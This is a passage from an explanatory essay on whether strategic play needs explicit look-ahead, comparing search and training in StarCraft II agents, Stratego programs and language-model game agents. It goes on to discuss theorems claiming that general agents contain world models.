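The two MuZero rows use the same network, so the difference between them shows the effect of look-ahead. Search added 153 points, which corresponds to winning about 71 per cent of games against the version without it. It also raised the agent's worst result against any reference opponent from 30 to 50 per cent. The reference opponents apparently include the agent itself, so the worst result cannot exceed 50 per cent, and reaching that figure means that no other reference opponent won more than half its games against the agent.

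The best-rated agent trained on rewards without search finished only 15 points behind the searching agent. It started from an imitation network and learned from the results of the recorded games. The final AlphaStar was nearly 1,400 points ahead of both. Mathieu and colleagues point out that it used several orders of magnitude more computing power, and it also learned from games it played itself. So in StarCraft II, more training has produced a far larger gain than search. It is still unknown whether search would have improved the final AlphaStar. A stronger policy makes fewer mistakes for search to correct, but a better value function would make the search more reliable.

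The search probably helped mainly with short-term choices. The recordings contain only the moments when a player acted, which are about half a second apart on average, so a search ten decisions deep covers about five seconds. Beyond that, the agent depends on its estimate of who is winning.

Search was harmful when the researchers used it to train the policy, which collapsed onto a few actions whose value the network overestimated. A search looks for actions with high estimates, and some estimates are too high among actions that rarely occur in the recordings. A policy that learns to copy the search's choices also copies these errors. *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) reports that the same method worked well on Atari video games, but an Atari game offers at most 18 actions. The results partly support AlphaStar's designers, who had cited imperfect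 models as a reason to avoid search, although even this imperfect model was useful during play.

Mathieu and colleagues also tested imitation agents with and without memory against the built-in bot. The agent with an LSTM won 70 per cent of its games, and the one with no memory won 84 per cent. An agent without memory can react to what it has already built, but it cannot carry a plan from one decision to the next inside its network, so beating this bot evidently does not require a stored plan. Memory may matter more at a higher level of play, since an agent with a transformer for its memory won 89 per cent after twice as much training.

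### Predicting the next five seconds

*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes StarWM, a language model trained to predict what a player will see five seconds after taking certain actions. It learned from about 50,000 examples taken from games between a scripted program and the built-in bot. A second language model, Qwen3, plays the game. Qwen3 proposes an action, StarWM describes the likely result in text, and Qwen3 keeps or revises its proposal.

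In one case, Qwen3 proposed building a supply depot, which provides the supply a player needs to support more units. StarWM predicted that this would leave only 50 minerals, while the player already had 18 unused supply. Qwen3 trained a worker instead. This falls slightly short of explicit planning as defined earlier, because the program simulates only one proposal and doesn't compare the predicted results of several.

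With the larger of two Qwen3 models, adding StarWM raised the win rate from 20 to 50 per cent against the level 5 bot, from 25 to 40 at level 6, and from 20 to 50 at level 7. Level 7 is apparently the same bot that Mathieu and colleagues used. Each figure comes from only 20 games, but across all three levels the program won 28 of 60 games with StarWM and 13 of 60 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

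Some of this gain could have come from letting Qwen3 think twice. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the smaller Qwen3 model at level 7:

| What the program does | Games won out of 20 | Supply block rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Proposes an action and carries it out | 0 | 59% |
| Also reconsiders the action | 1 | 9% |
| Also sees a prediction from an untrained model | 2 | 10% |
| Sees StarWM's prediction instead | 4 | 6% |

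The supply block rate measures how often a player cannot produce units for lack of supply. Reconsidering without any prediction produced nearly all of the improvement in this rate. The wins suggest that accurate predictions helped further, but four wins against one or two are too few to be sure. The experiment's design can separate the effect of look-ahead from that of extra thinking, but measuring the effect would take many more games.

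StarWM predicted the player's own side well but the enemy poorly. Its average error for the positions of the player's units and buildings was 3.5, compared with 8.4 for a forecast that nothing would change. For the visible enemy, its error was 18.1, worse than the no-change forecast's 16.1. This kind of look-ahead can prevent a shortage of minerals, but AlphaStar could not have used it to predict whether MaNa's transport was coming back.

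It is also slow. With the smaller model, each decision took 11.6 seconds on average, more than twice the length of play that StarWM predicts. Zhang and colleagues paused the game while the models worked, as most researchers do with language models in StarCraft II. AlphaStar waited about 0.37 seconds between observations while the game kept running.

### Stratego with and without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Pieces reveal their types only when they fight. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements, so a search has no single known position to start from. However, players take turns and have several seconds for each move.

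DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by model-free self-play and did not search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that it reached the top three on Gravon, an online platform. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe a later program, Ataraxos, which also learned by self-play but searches before each move:

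1. A *belief network* proposes likely arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, based on what the program has seen.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays out continuations from these arrangements, up to 40 moves deep. Its ordinary policy chooses the moves for both sides.
3. The value function rates the positions at the end, and the program averages the ratings for each candidate.
4. The program raises the probabilities of the better candidates, without moving too far from its original policy, and draws its move from the result.

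This is explicit planning in the full sense, and the whole procedure takes about 1.3 seconds per move. Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that it would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Search during a game | No | Yes |
| Training games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
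| Estimated training cost | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Main test | 42 wins in 50 games on Gravon | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against Niemeijer |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

Sokota and colleagues argue that DeepNash's Gravon opponents were far below the top level because most strong players had left the site by then. They built the rival program, so they have an interest in this comparison, but DeepNash's results in 2023 support their claim. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met there, including Niemeijer.

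Ataraxos is almost certainly stronger than DeepNash, but search is only one of the differences between them. Ataraxos also used transformer networks, a new way of keeping self-play stable, and a simulator that ran millions of moves per second. Greater computing power does not explain its strength, because it used far less in training than DeepNash did. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so the two programs cannot play each other.

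A better measure of what search contributed is the same Ataraxos network with and without it:

| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---:|
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search 10 moves deep, with a fifth of the continuations | 2,169 |
| Full search, but without learned beliefs about hidden pieces | 2,148 |
| No search | 2,095 |
| Search that may depart freely from the original policy | 1,733 |

Search added 123 points to Ataraxos's rating in Stratego, which would normally mean winning about 67 per cent of games against the version without it. Sokota and colleagues warn that Stratego ratings can exaggerate such differences. They found a similar benefit in the card game *dou dizhu*, where Ataraxos with search clearly beat its network playing without search over 10,000 deals.

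The last row shows that search can hurt play when its model of the opponent is wrong. The simulated opponent plays exactly like Ataraxos, so an unrestricted search finds moves that exploit patterns in Ataraxos's own play and fail against anyone else. This search performed far worse than no search. Adding search to OpenAI Five would have carried the same risk.

The network was already very strong without search. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces per player, it beat three of the world's four top-ranked players over 50 games each, with a combined 91 wins, 50 losses and 9 draws. Its closest series was against Niemeijer, with 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws. With search added, the program beat him with 31 wins, 14 losses and 5 draws. Counting draws as half a win, its score rose from 55 to 67 per cent, although Niemeijer had already had 50 games to learn its style. A change of this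 size over 50 games could still be due to chance.

No one reported a similar series against Niemeijer in the full game with search turned off. If search also added 123 rating points against him, the network alone would have scored about 74 per cent, compared with the 85 per cent that Ataraxos achieved. This estimate is rough because the rating comes from games against another program, but it suggests that most of Ataraxos's advantage over the best human players came from training.

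Training must also have given the policy and value function most of their long-range strategy, and search corrects individual decisions within it. Ataraxos's self-play games lasted about 1,300 moves on average, counting both players, so a search 40 moves deep covers about 3 per cent of a game.

Applying this method to StarCraft II would be difficult. Ataraxos has the exact rules of Stratego and can simulate the game very quickly while its opponent waits. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems where a fast, accurate simulator can be built.

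### Plans written in words

Language-model agents plan in a different way. Most of them build on TextStarCraft II, an interface from 2024. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) says this interface leaves out the control of individual units and presents the game as a high-level strategic problem. The model reads a summary of the situation and issues commands such as expanding or attacking, and ordinary code carries them out. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) describes most of the models first tested this way as stronger than the level 5 bot, though GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, won only 12 of 20 games at that level. Many of these tests pause the game while the model decides, including the StarCraft II test in *Orak* (2025), a collection of video games for testing language models.

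*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plays without pausing the game. It combines JEV, a fast model that picks one command at a time from a list, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which writes a new plan about once a minute. Each plan includes targets for workers and bases, the units to produce, the minerals to reserve for future purchases, and when the army should attack or retreat. JEV typically responds in 0.42 seconds. A complete game costs about $3.71, nearly all of it for GPT-6.

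On its own, JEV played for 20 minutes against the level 2 bot without winning or founding a second base. The list offered only commands that the player could currently afford, so a new base appeared only after JEV had turned down cheaper purchases for long enough to save for one. With a plan in force, the software hides lower-priority purchases until the player has enough minerals. The combined system won all four of its games at levels 5 to 7, including two at level 7. It never ordered an attack in its game at level 8, where the bot can see more of the map than the rules allow, and it lost.

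Ma and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not isolate the effect of planning. When they added GPT-6, they also improved the lists of commands and the way the software executed them, and JEV played only one full game alone. A test on 35 small battles has the same problem. In that test, the combined system destroyed an average of 38 per cent of enemy units, compared with 17 per cent for JEV, but won only 7 of 105 battles.

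A written plan does not necessarily involve look-ahead either. GPT-6 may consider consequences when it writes the plan, but the system has no game model to check them against. Much of the benefit could come from sticking to a course of action. A rule to save for a second base, or to continue an attack once it has begun, keeps JEV from switching goals every second, even if no part of the system predicts what will happen. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar learned to persist in this way without written plans, at least well enough to build economies and complete attacks.

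No one appears to have tested these agents against AlphaStar or in rated games against people, so the built-in bot is the only common measure. StarWM's agent won half its games against the bot at level 7. JEV-Star won both of its games at that level, but an agent only as strong as the bot would do that a quarter of the time. The final AlphaStar won 100 per cent of its games against the bot, and even its predecessors trained only by imitation won most of theirs. On Mathieu and colleagues' scale, an agent equal to the bot would beat the final AlphaStar about once in 80,000 games. The formula is unreliable over such a large gap, but AlphaStar is clearly much stronger than the bot. AlphaStar also controlled every unit itself, while ordinary code does part of that work for the language models.

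### The proposed League of Legends match

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, and T1, the world champions of League of Legends, a team game similar to Dota 2. Grok would watch the screen through a camera and react and click no faster than a professional. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, T1 accepted, and its best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said he believed his team could win. PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed* repeats a Business Insider report that a group of xAI employees was working on teaching Grok the game.

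The camera would remove the advantage of direct access to game data, which both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had. If the model won, xAI would still need to test it without look-ahead to learn how much look-ahead contributed. The match had no date as of April 2026, and there appear to be no later reports of it taking place.

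## Arguments over whether strategy requires simulating consequences

People who agree on how OpenAI Five and AlphaStar worked still draw opposite conclusions from their success. Some of the disagreement comes from the ambiguity of the word "requires". Good strategy might require simulating consequences at the moment of decision, or only at some point in training. It might also require no simulation, only a network that contains enough information to predict the game.

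### Success without explicit planning

The most direct argument treats the two programs as a counterexample:

- OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not plan explicitly during a game.
- They played strategically at a top human level.
- Therefore, strategic play at that level does not require explicit planning.

The conclusion follows because one counterexample refutes a claim of necessity. The designs of the programs support the first premise, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that the programs played strategically.

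Korzekwa came close to this argument when he wrote that some tasks that seem to need long-term planning may not need it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had defended a much broader view in 1991. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes him as claiming that the world is its own best model, and that all intelligent behaviour can come from agents that simply perceive and act. Success at two video games is far too little evidence for such a broad claim.

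In an online discussion of AlphaStar, one commenter offered Go as another counterexample. The policy network of DeepMind's Go program plays at a professional level without tree search, even in positions absent from its training. Another participant objected that the network had trained on games played with search, so it may have learned some of what the search found. The first commenter thought search had mainly made training more stable and perhaps ten times faster.

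This objection doesn't apply to OpenAI Five, which learned to play without search or recordings of human games. AlphaStar is a less clear example because it began by imitating people who had presumably thought ahead.

The networks may have learned to plan internally, and no published study has ruled this out, so the argument does not establish that strategy is possible without any kind of planning. The Sokoban networks show that training can produce such planning even when nobody designs it. Explicit planning can also still help, since search improved the play of trained networks in StarCraft II and Stratego.

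### Were the wins strategic?

A few days after DeepMind published its *Nature* paper, a contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as orthonormal denied that AlphaStar really handled the strategy part of real-time strategy. Applied to the question of simulation, the argument in orthonormal's *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) is:

- Real strategy involves causal reasoning of the form "if I did X then they could do Y, so I'd better do X'".
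- AlphaStar had no representation of such reasoning. When one agent in the league learned to punish X, training replaced the agents that did X.
- AlphaStar won through a few solid builds and excellent unit control.
- Its success is therefore no evidence that strategy can do without causal reasoning.

Orthonormal's main evidence was AlphaStar's building placement. A single building's position matters little, but the layout of the whole base matters a great deal when an enemy attacks. In one game, AlphaStar walled in its new Terran units with its own factories. It could have let them out by lifting a factory off the ground, but it instead destroyed one building and started rebuilding it before the units had left. A reader who checked the recording found that this game was played by a version from the middle of training, not the final one.

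Orthonormal also described how a weakness in one agent's play could weaken other agents in the league. The Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that a prepared player could stop easily. The Terran and Protoss agents therefore never practised against a Zerg player who built up for the late game, and did worse against people who played that way.

The post claimed that AlphaStar practically never beat the best players and that DeepMind was giving up. Soon after, a newer version won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. In a follow-up comment, orthonormal withdrew the claim about giving up but stood by the rest. AlphaStar had lost as Terran because it kept building units suited to stopping an early attack, even after Serral's late-game army began destroying them. In its wins as Protoss, it left gaps between its buildings and made up for poor unit choices with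 superb control. Two of the four wins were very narrow.

Another participant thought the Serral result was misleading, because a streamer at the same event had won seven of his ten games against the program and seemed to understand its play by the end. Serral had also played without a warm-up or his own equipment.

Other observers partly agreed with orthonormal. Irpan reported a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won anyway through very good mechanics. A commenter first wrote that it scouted only for enemy units, not buildings, but corrected this after Vinyals and TLO discussed examples on a StarCraft show. AlphaStar did look for particular buildings early on, but it was worse at scouting than at other things.

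AlphaStar's practice of building extra workers, which many had considered a discovery, did not catch on. Nearly two years later, after 1,003 more games in the professional league GSL, a commenter knew of no player who had copied it to protect against raids.

The post is persuasive about AlphaStar's weaknesses, but it infers too much from them about what happened inside the network. Building the wrong units against Serral could be a learned habit or the result of implicit planning with a poor model of the late game. Human players make such mistakes even though they reason about causes.

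Execution cannot explain everything either, because AlphaStar remained strong when DeepMind limited how fast it could act. The main agents also learned to beat most of the strategies DeepMind had kept out of the league, although orthonormal wrote that AlphaStar had no decent response to strategies it had not evolved.

Orthonormal also made a more general claim, that known forms of reinforcement learning could never produce genuine causal reasoning. One commenter asked what "genuine" meant, and argued that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find. The later Sokoban studies support the commenter's argument, because those networks learned to plan from rewards alone. The studies refute "never", at least for a small puzzle with no hidden information, but they don't address the claim about AlphaStar.

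Even if orthonormal is entirely right about AlphaStar, it still outranked nearly all human players. Most people would have said those players were competing at strategy. If AlphaStar beat them without any causal reasoning, either much of what people call strategy does not require such reasoning, or strategy decides fewer games than players believe.

### Foresight from training

Orthonormal's post also suggests that AlphaStar's apparent foresight came from training. Agents played an enormous number of simulated games, and training moved the policy away from choices that lost. The resulting policy, which the value function had helped to produce, held a compressed record of those results, so the finished program could act like a player who had thought ahead. On this argument, strategy does require working out consequences, but the two programs did this during training. That is a fair description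 and a good reason not to say that they did without simulation altogether, but the claim that they did not plan explicitly when choosing an action still stands. Stored foresight is also more limited than search with an accurate model, because it covers only situations similar to those in training.

### The world-model theorem

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, approached the question mathematically. They proved that an agent which can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whatever its design or training. They call this result "no model-free path to general agents". It rests on the following assumptions:

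- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions. It can eventually get from any state to any other.
- The probability P that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* depends only on *s* and *a*, and never changes.
- The agent sees the complete state and does not choose at random.
- The agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The number *n* is the goal's *depth*.
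- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its maximum failure rate.

Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a certain jump succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and an observer wants to find out that rate. The observer gives the agent a choice of two goals. The agent can press the left button and then make 100 jumps of which at most *k* succeed, or press the right button and then make 100 jumps of which more than *k* succeed.

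A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. It presses the right button when *k* is 50 and the left button when *k* is 90. An optimal agent switches from right to left when *k* goes from 69 to 70, so the observer can infer a success rate of about 70 per cent from the button presses, without seeing any jumps.

In this example the goals have a depth of 201, with one sub-goal for the button, 100 for attempting the jumps and 100 for their results. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the formula guarantees an error of no more than about 0.05. Deeper goals and lower failure rates give a more accurate model.

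Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

The theorem has an exception for agents that pursue only immediate goals, which the next state must satisfy. If such an agent prefers one action to another, an observer learns at most that the first is at least as likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices put no limits on either action's probability of success, so both might succeed nearly always or hardly ever.

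For agents with longer goals, the theorem shows that the policy contains the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to plan. The agent in the example could have learned each button press as a habit, and the observer would still arrive at 70 per cent. The paper's title in the conference proceedings is *General agents need world models*, but "contain" describes the result better than "need".

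This use of "world model" is also looser than one might expect, since it is the observer who turns choices into predictions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that some people regard any policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

### Why the theorem does not cover the two programs

Both programs trained mainly to win, and nobody could give them the bets that the proof relies on. Winning takes a long time, so the exception for immediate goals does not apply to them either. The theorem does not establish what an agent must know if it pursues one distant goal.

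Such an agent may need much less information. Suppose building anti-air defences is the best choice whenever the chance of an air attack is above 20 per cent. A program that always builds them in a certain situation plays correctly whether the true chance is 30 or 90 per cent. An observer can learn from its behaviour only that the chance is probably above 20 per cent. To find the exact value, the observer would have to change the program's goal, for example by making the defences count for less, and see when it stops building them.

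*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) quantifies this difference. If an environment has *n* states and *m* actions, the optimal policy for a single reward function contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. Describing an arbitrary environment of this size takes 20 × 5 × 19, or 1,900, independent probabilities, so the policy provides about a fortieth of a bit for each. Specifying a probability as one of a hundred possible values would take 6.6 bits. The calculation assumes an optimal agent that sees everything, so it does not measure what AlphaStar knew, but it shows that a perfect policy for one goal need contain only a little of the information required to describe its environment.

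AlphaStar comes slightly closer to the theorem's assumptions because it could receive a human strategy, *z*, as an input. An experimenter could use *z* to request different build orders, but could not ask AlphaStar to bet on how often an attack would succeed. No one has shown that AlphaStar followed the requested build orders nearly as well as possible. It also played without *z* on the ladder.

Another assumption is that the agent sees the complete state, which is false under the fog of war. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible.

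An earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, doesn't require many goals, but it may not apply to the two programs. It concerns agents that keep performing well when their environment changes. *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* gives the intuition that an agent can control an outcome under many different disturbances only if it has learned what causes that outcome. The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. The programs' defeats by unfamiliar tactics also suggest that they were not robust enough for the theorem to apply.

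### Extensions and criticism

Several researchers have since weakened the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and cannot see the complete state, as long as the failure rate is below one half. For agents that see the complete state and do not choose at random, it also proves that goals offering a choice between two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent has to master.

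He points out that the goals in his extension to hidden information refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. He adds that the result might fail if agents also had to achieve their goals quickly. Speed matters in StarCraft II and Dota 2 because agents face an opponent.

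Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, take a different approach to hidden information by letting the observer restart the environment and return the agent to a similar situation to question it again. Their agent must have learned to predict its own observations, which is closer to what a player needs when fog hides part of the map. Games also restart, but the theorem still requires a rich set of goals.

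In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a result about memory that applies more closely to the two programs. Suppose a StarCraft player scouts the enemy base early and finds the opponent preparing either aircraft or ground troops. Two minutes later, the player's screen looks the same in both cases, but the best army is different. Any policy that does nearly as well as possible in both cases must have different memory contents in each.

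The theorem also gives a minimum difference between the two distributions of memory contents. Suppose good play always leads to this decision, choosing the wrong army lowers the player's expected score by 0.5, and the policy's average loss in each case is at most 0.05. The policy can then choose wrongly at most 10 per cent of the time in each case. Ignoring discounting, the two distributions must therefore differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

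This part of the result doesn't need a variety of goals, so it could apply to a program that only tries to win. But it requires remembering a fact about the opponent, not predicting what will happen next. Yamin and colleagues also show when memory allows an observer to reconstruct what each action leads to, but that result again requires many additional goals.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, criticise the assumption that an agent performs well at every goal. They prove that if an agent is less than optimal and reacts only to the current state and goal, its performance falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent that does a step 99 per cent as well as possible does only about 37 per cent as well as possible on a goal that repeats the step 100 times, because the shortfall compounds.

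This limits how widely the original theorem applies but doesn't refute it, because the proof by Richens and colleagues needs only a small set of goals up to a fixed depth. Lu and colleagues propose testing one transition at a time instead. If an agent does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, a tester can accurately estimate that transition's probability from the agent's choices, even if the agent does badly on other goals. But their procedure checks the estimate against the true probability, so it can certify an agent's knowledge only where the tester already knows that probability.

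Such a patchwork would fit what people observed in both games. OpenAI Five might have contained accurate information about group fights and very little about opponents who refuse to fight. But the method of Lu and colleagues still needs an agent that accepts different goals, so it couldn't be used to test this on an unmodified OpenAI Five.

### LeCun's case for world models

The idea that intelligent behaviour depends on an internal model is much older than these theorems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms try out alternatives in a small-scale internal model of reality before acting. In 1948, Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which a learned habit of turning left or right would not have enabled them to do.

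Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when he set out his proposal in 2022, makes a similar case for machines. His argument can be put as follows:

- A capable agent has to master new tasks with little practice, as people and animals do.
- Rewards carry too little information to teach an agent this. LeCun (2022) estimates that reinforcement learning provides a few bits for some of its samples, while predicting the next frames of a video provides millions of bits per sample.
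- An agent that has learned to predict the world from observation can use the same knowledge for many tasks, by working out which actions would achieve what it wants.
- Capable agents therefore need a world model and a way to plan with it.

LeCun (2024) says that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, and that "any house cat can plan complex actions". In his design, a world model predicts the states that would follow from a sequence of actions, a cost module rates them, and an actor searches for the sequence with the lowest cost. LeCun (2023) calls this kind of planning "energy minimization" and contrasts it with a single pass through a network, which he compares to subconscious thought. His position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, quoted in Wollowski (2024), proposes machines that act on "intrinsic objectives" instead of external rewards.

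VentureBeat's *Yann LeCun's vision for creating autonomous machines* describes two modes in LeCun's design. "Mode 1" reacts quickly by linking perception directly to action, while the slower "Mode 2" uses the world model. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are close to Mode 1 systems. Their success does not contradict LeCun, because he argues that capable agents need more than quick reactions, without claiming that such reactions can never win a game.

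The training of the two programs supports LeCun's point about rewards. OpenAI Five played for 45,000 years, about 20 million times as long as the learner driver practises. The comparison favours the driver, who only has to become competent, while OpenAI Five beat world champions. The driver also starts with 17 years of experience of how objects move, but that is the kind of knowledge LeCun wants machines to acquire first. In DeepMind's experiments, AlphaStar learned very little from rewards until it had imitated people.

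The argument gives good reasons to expect that a world model would make learning faster and more general, but it doesn't show that one is necessary, because an agent might reach the same ability without one through much more training. The Sokoban networks also show that an agent can benefit from a world model without planning explicitly.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues against making a world model part of the definition of reasoning, because this confuses the information a system has with the computation it performs. A chess player can know the rules perfectly but move without thinking, or think carefully about a position they have misread. A system that has a world model may also use it badly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) reports that agents based on vision-language models generally did worse when their instructions forced them to consult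 a world model than when they could choose whether to do so. LeCun could reply that these agents received the model as an optional extra, whereas his design builds planning around it from the start.
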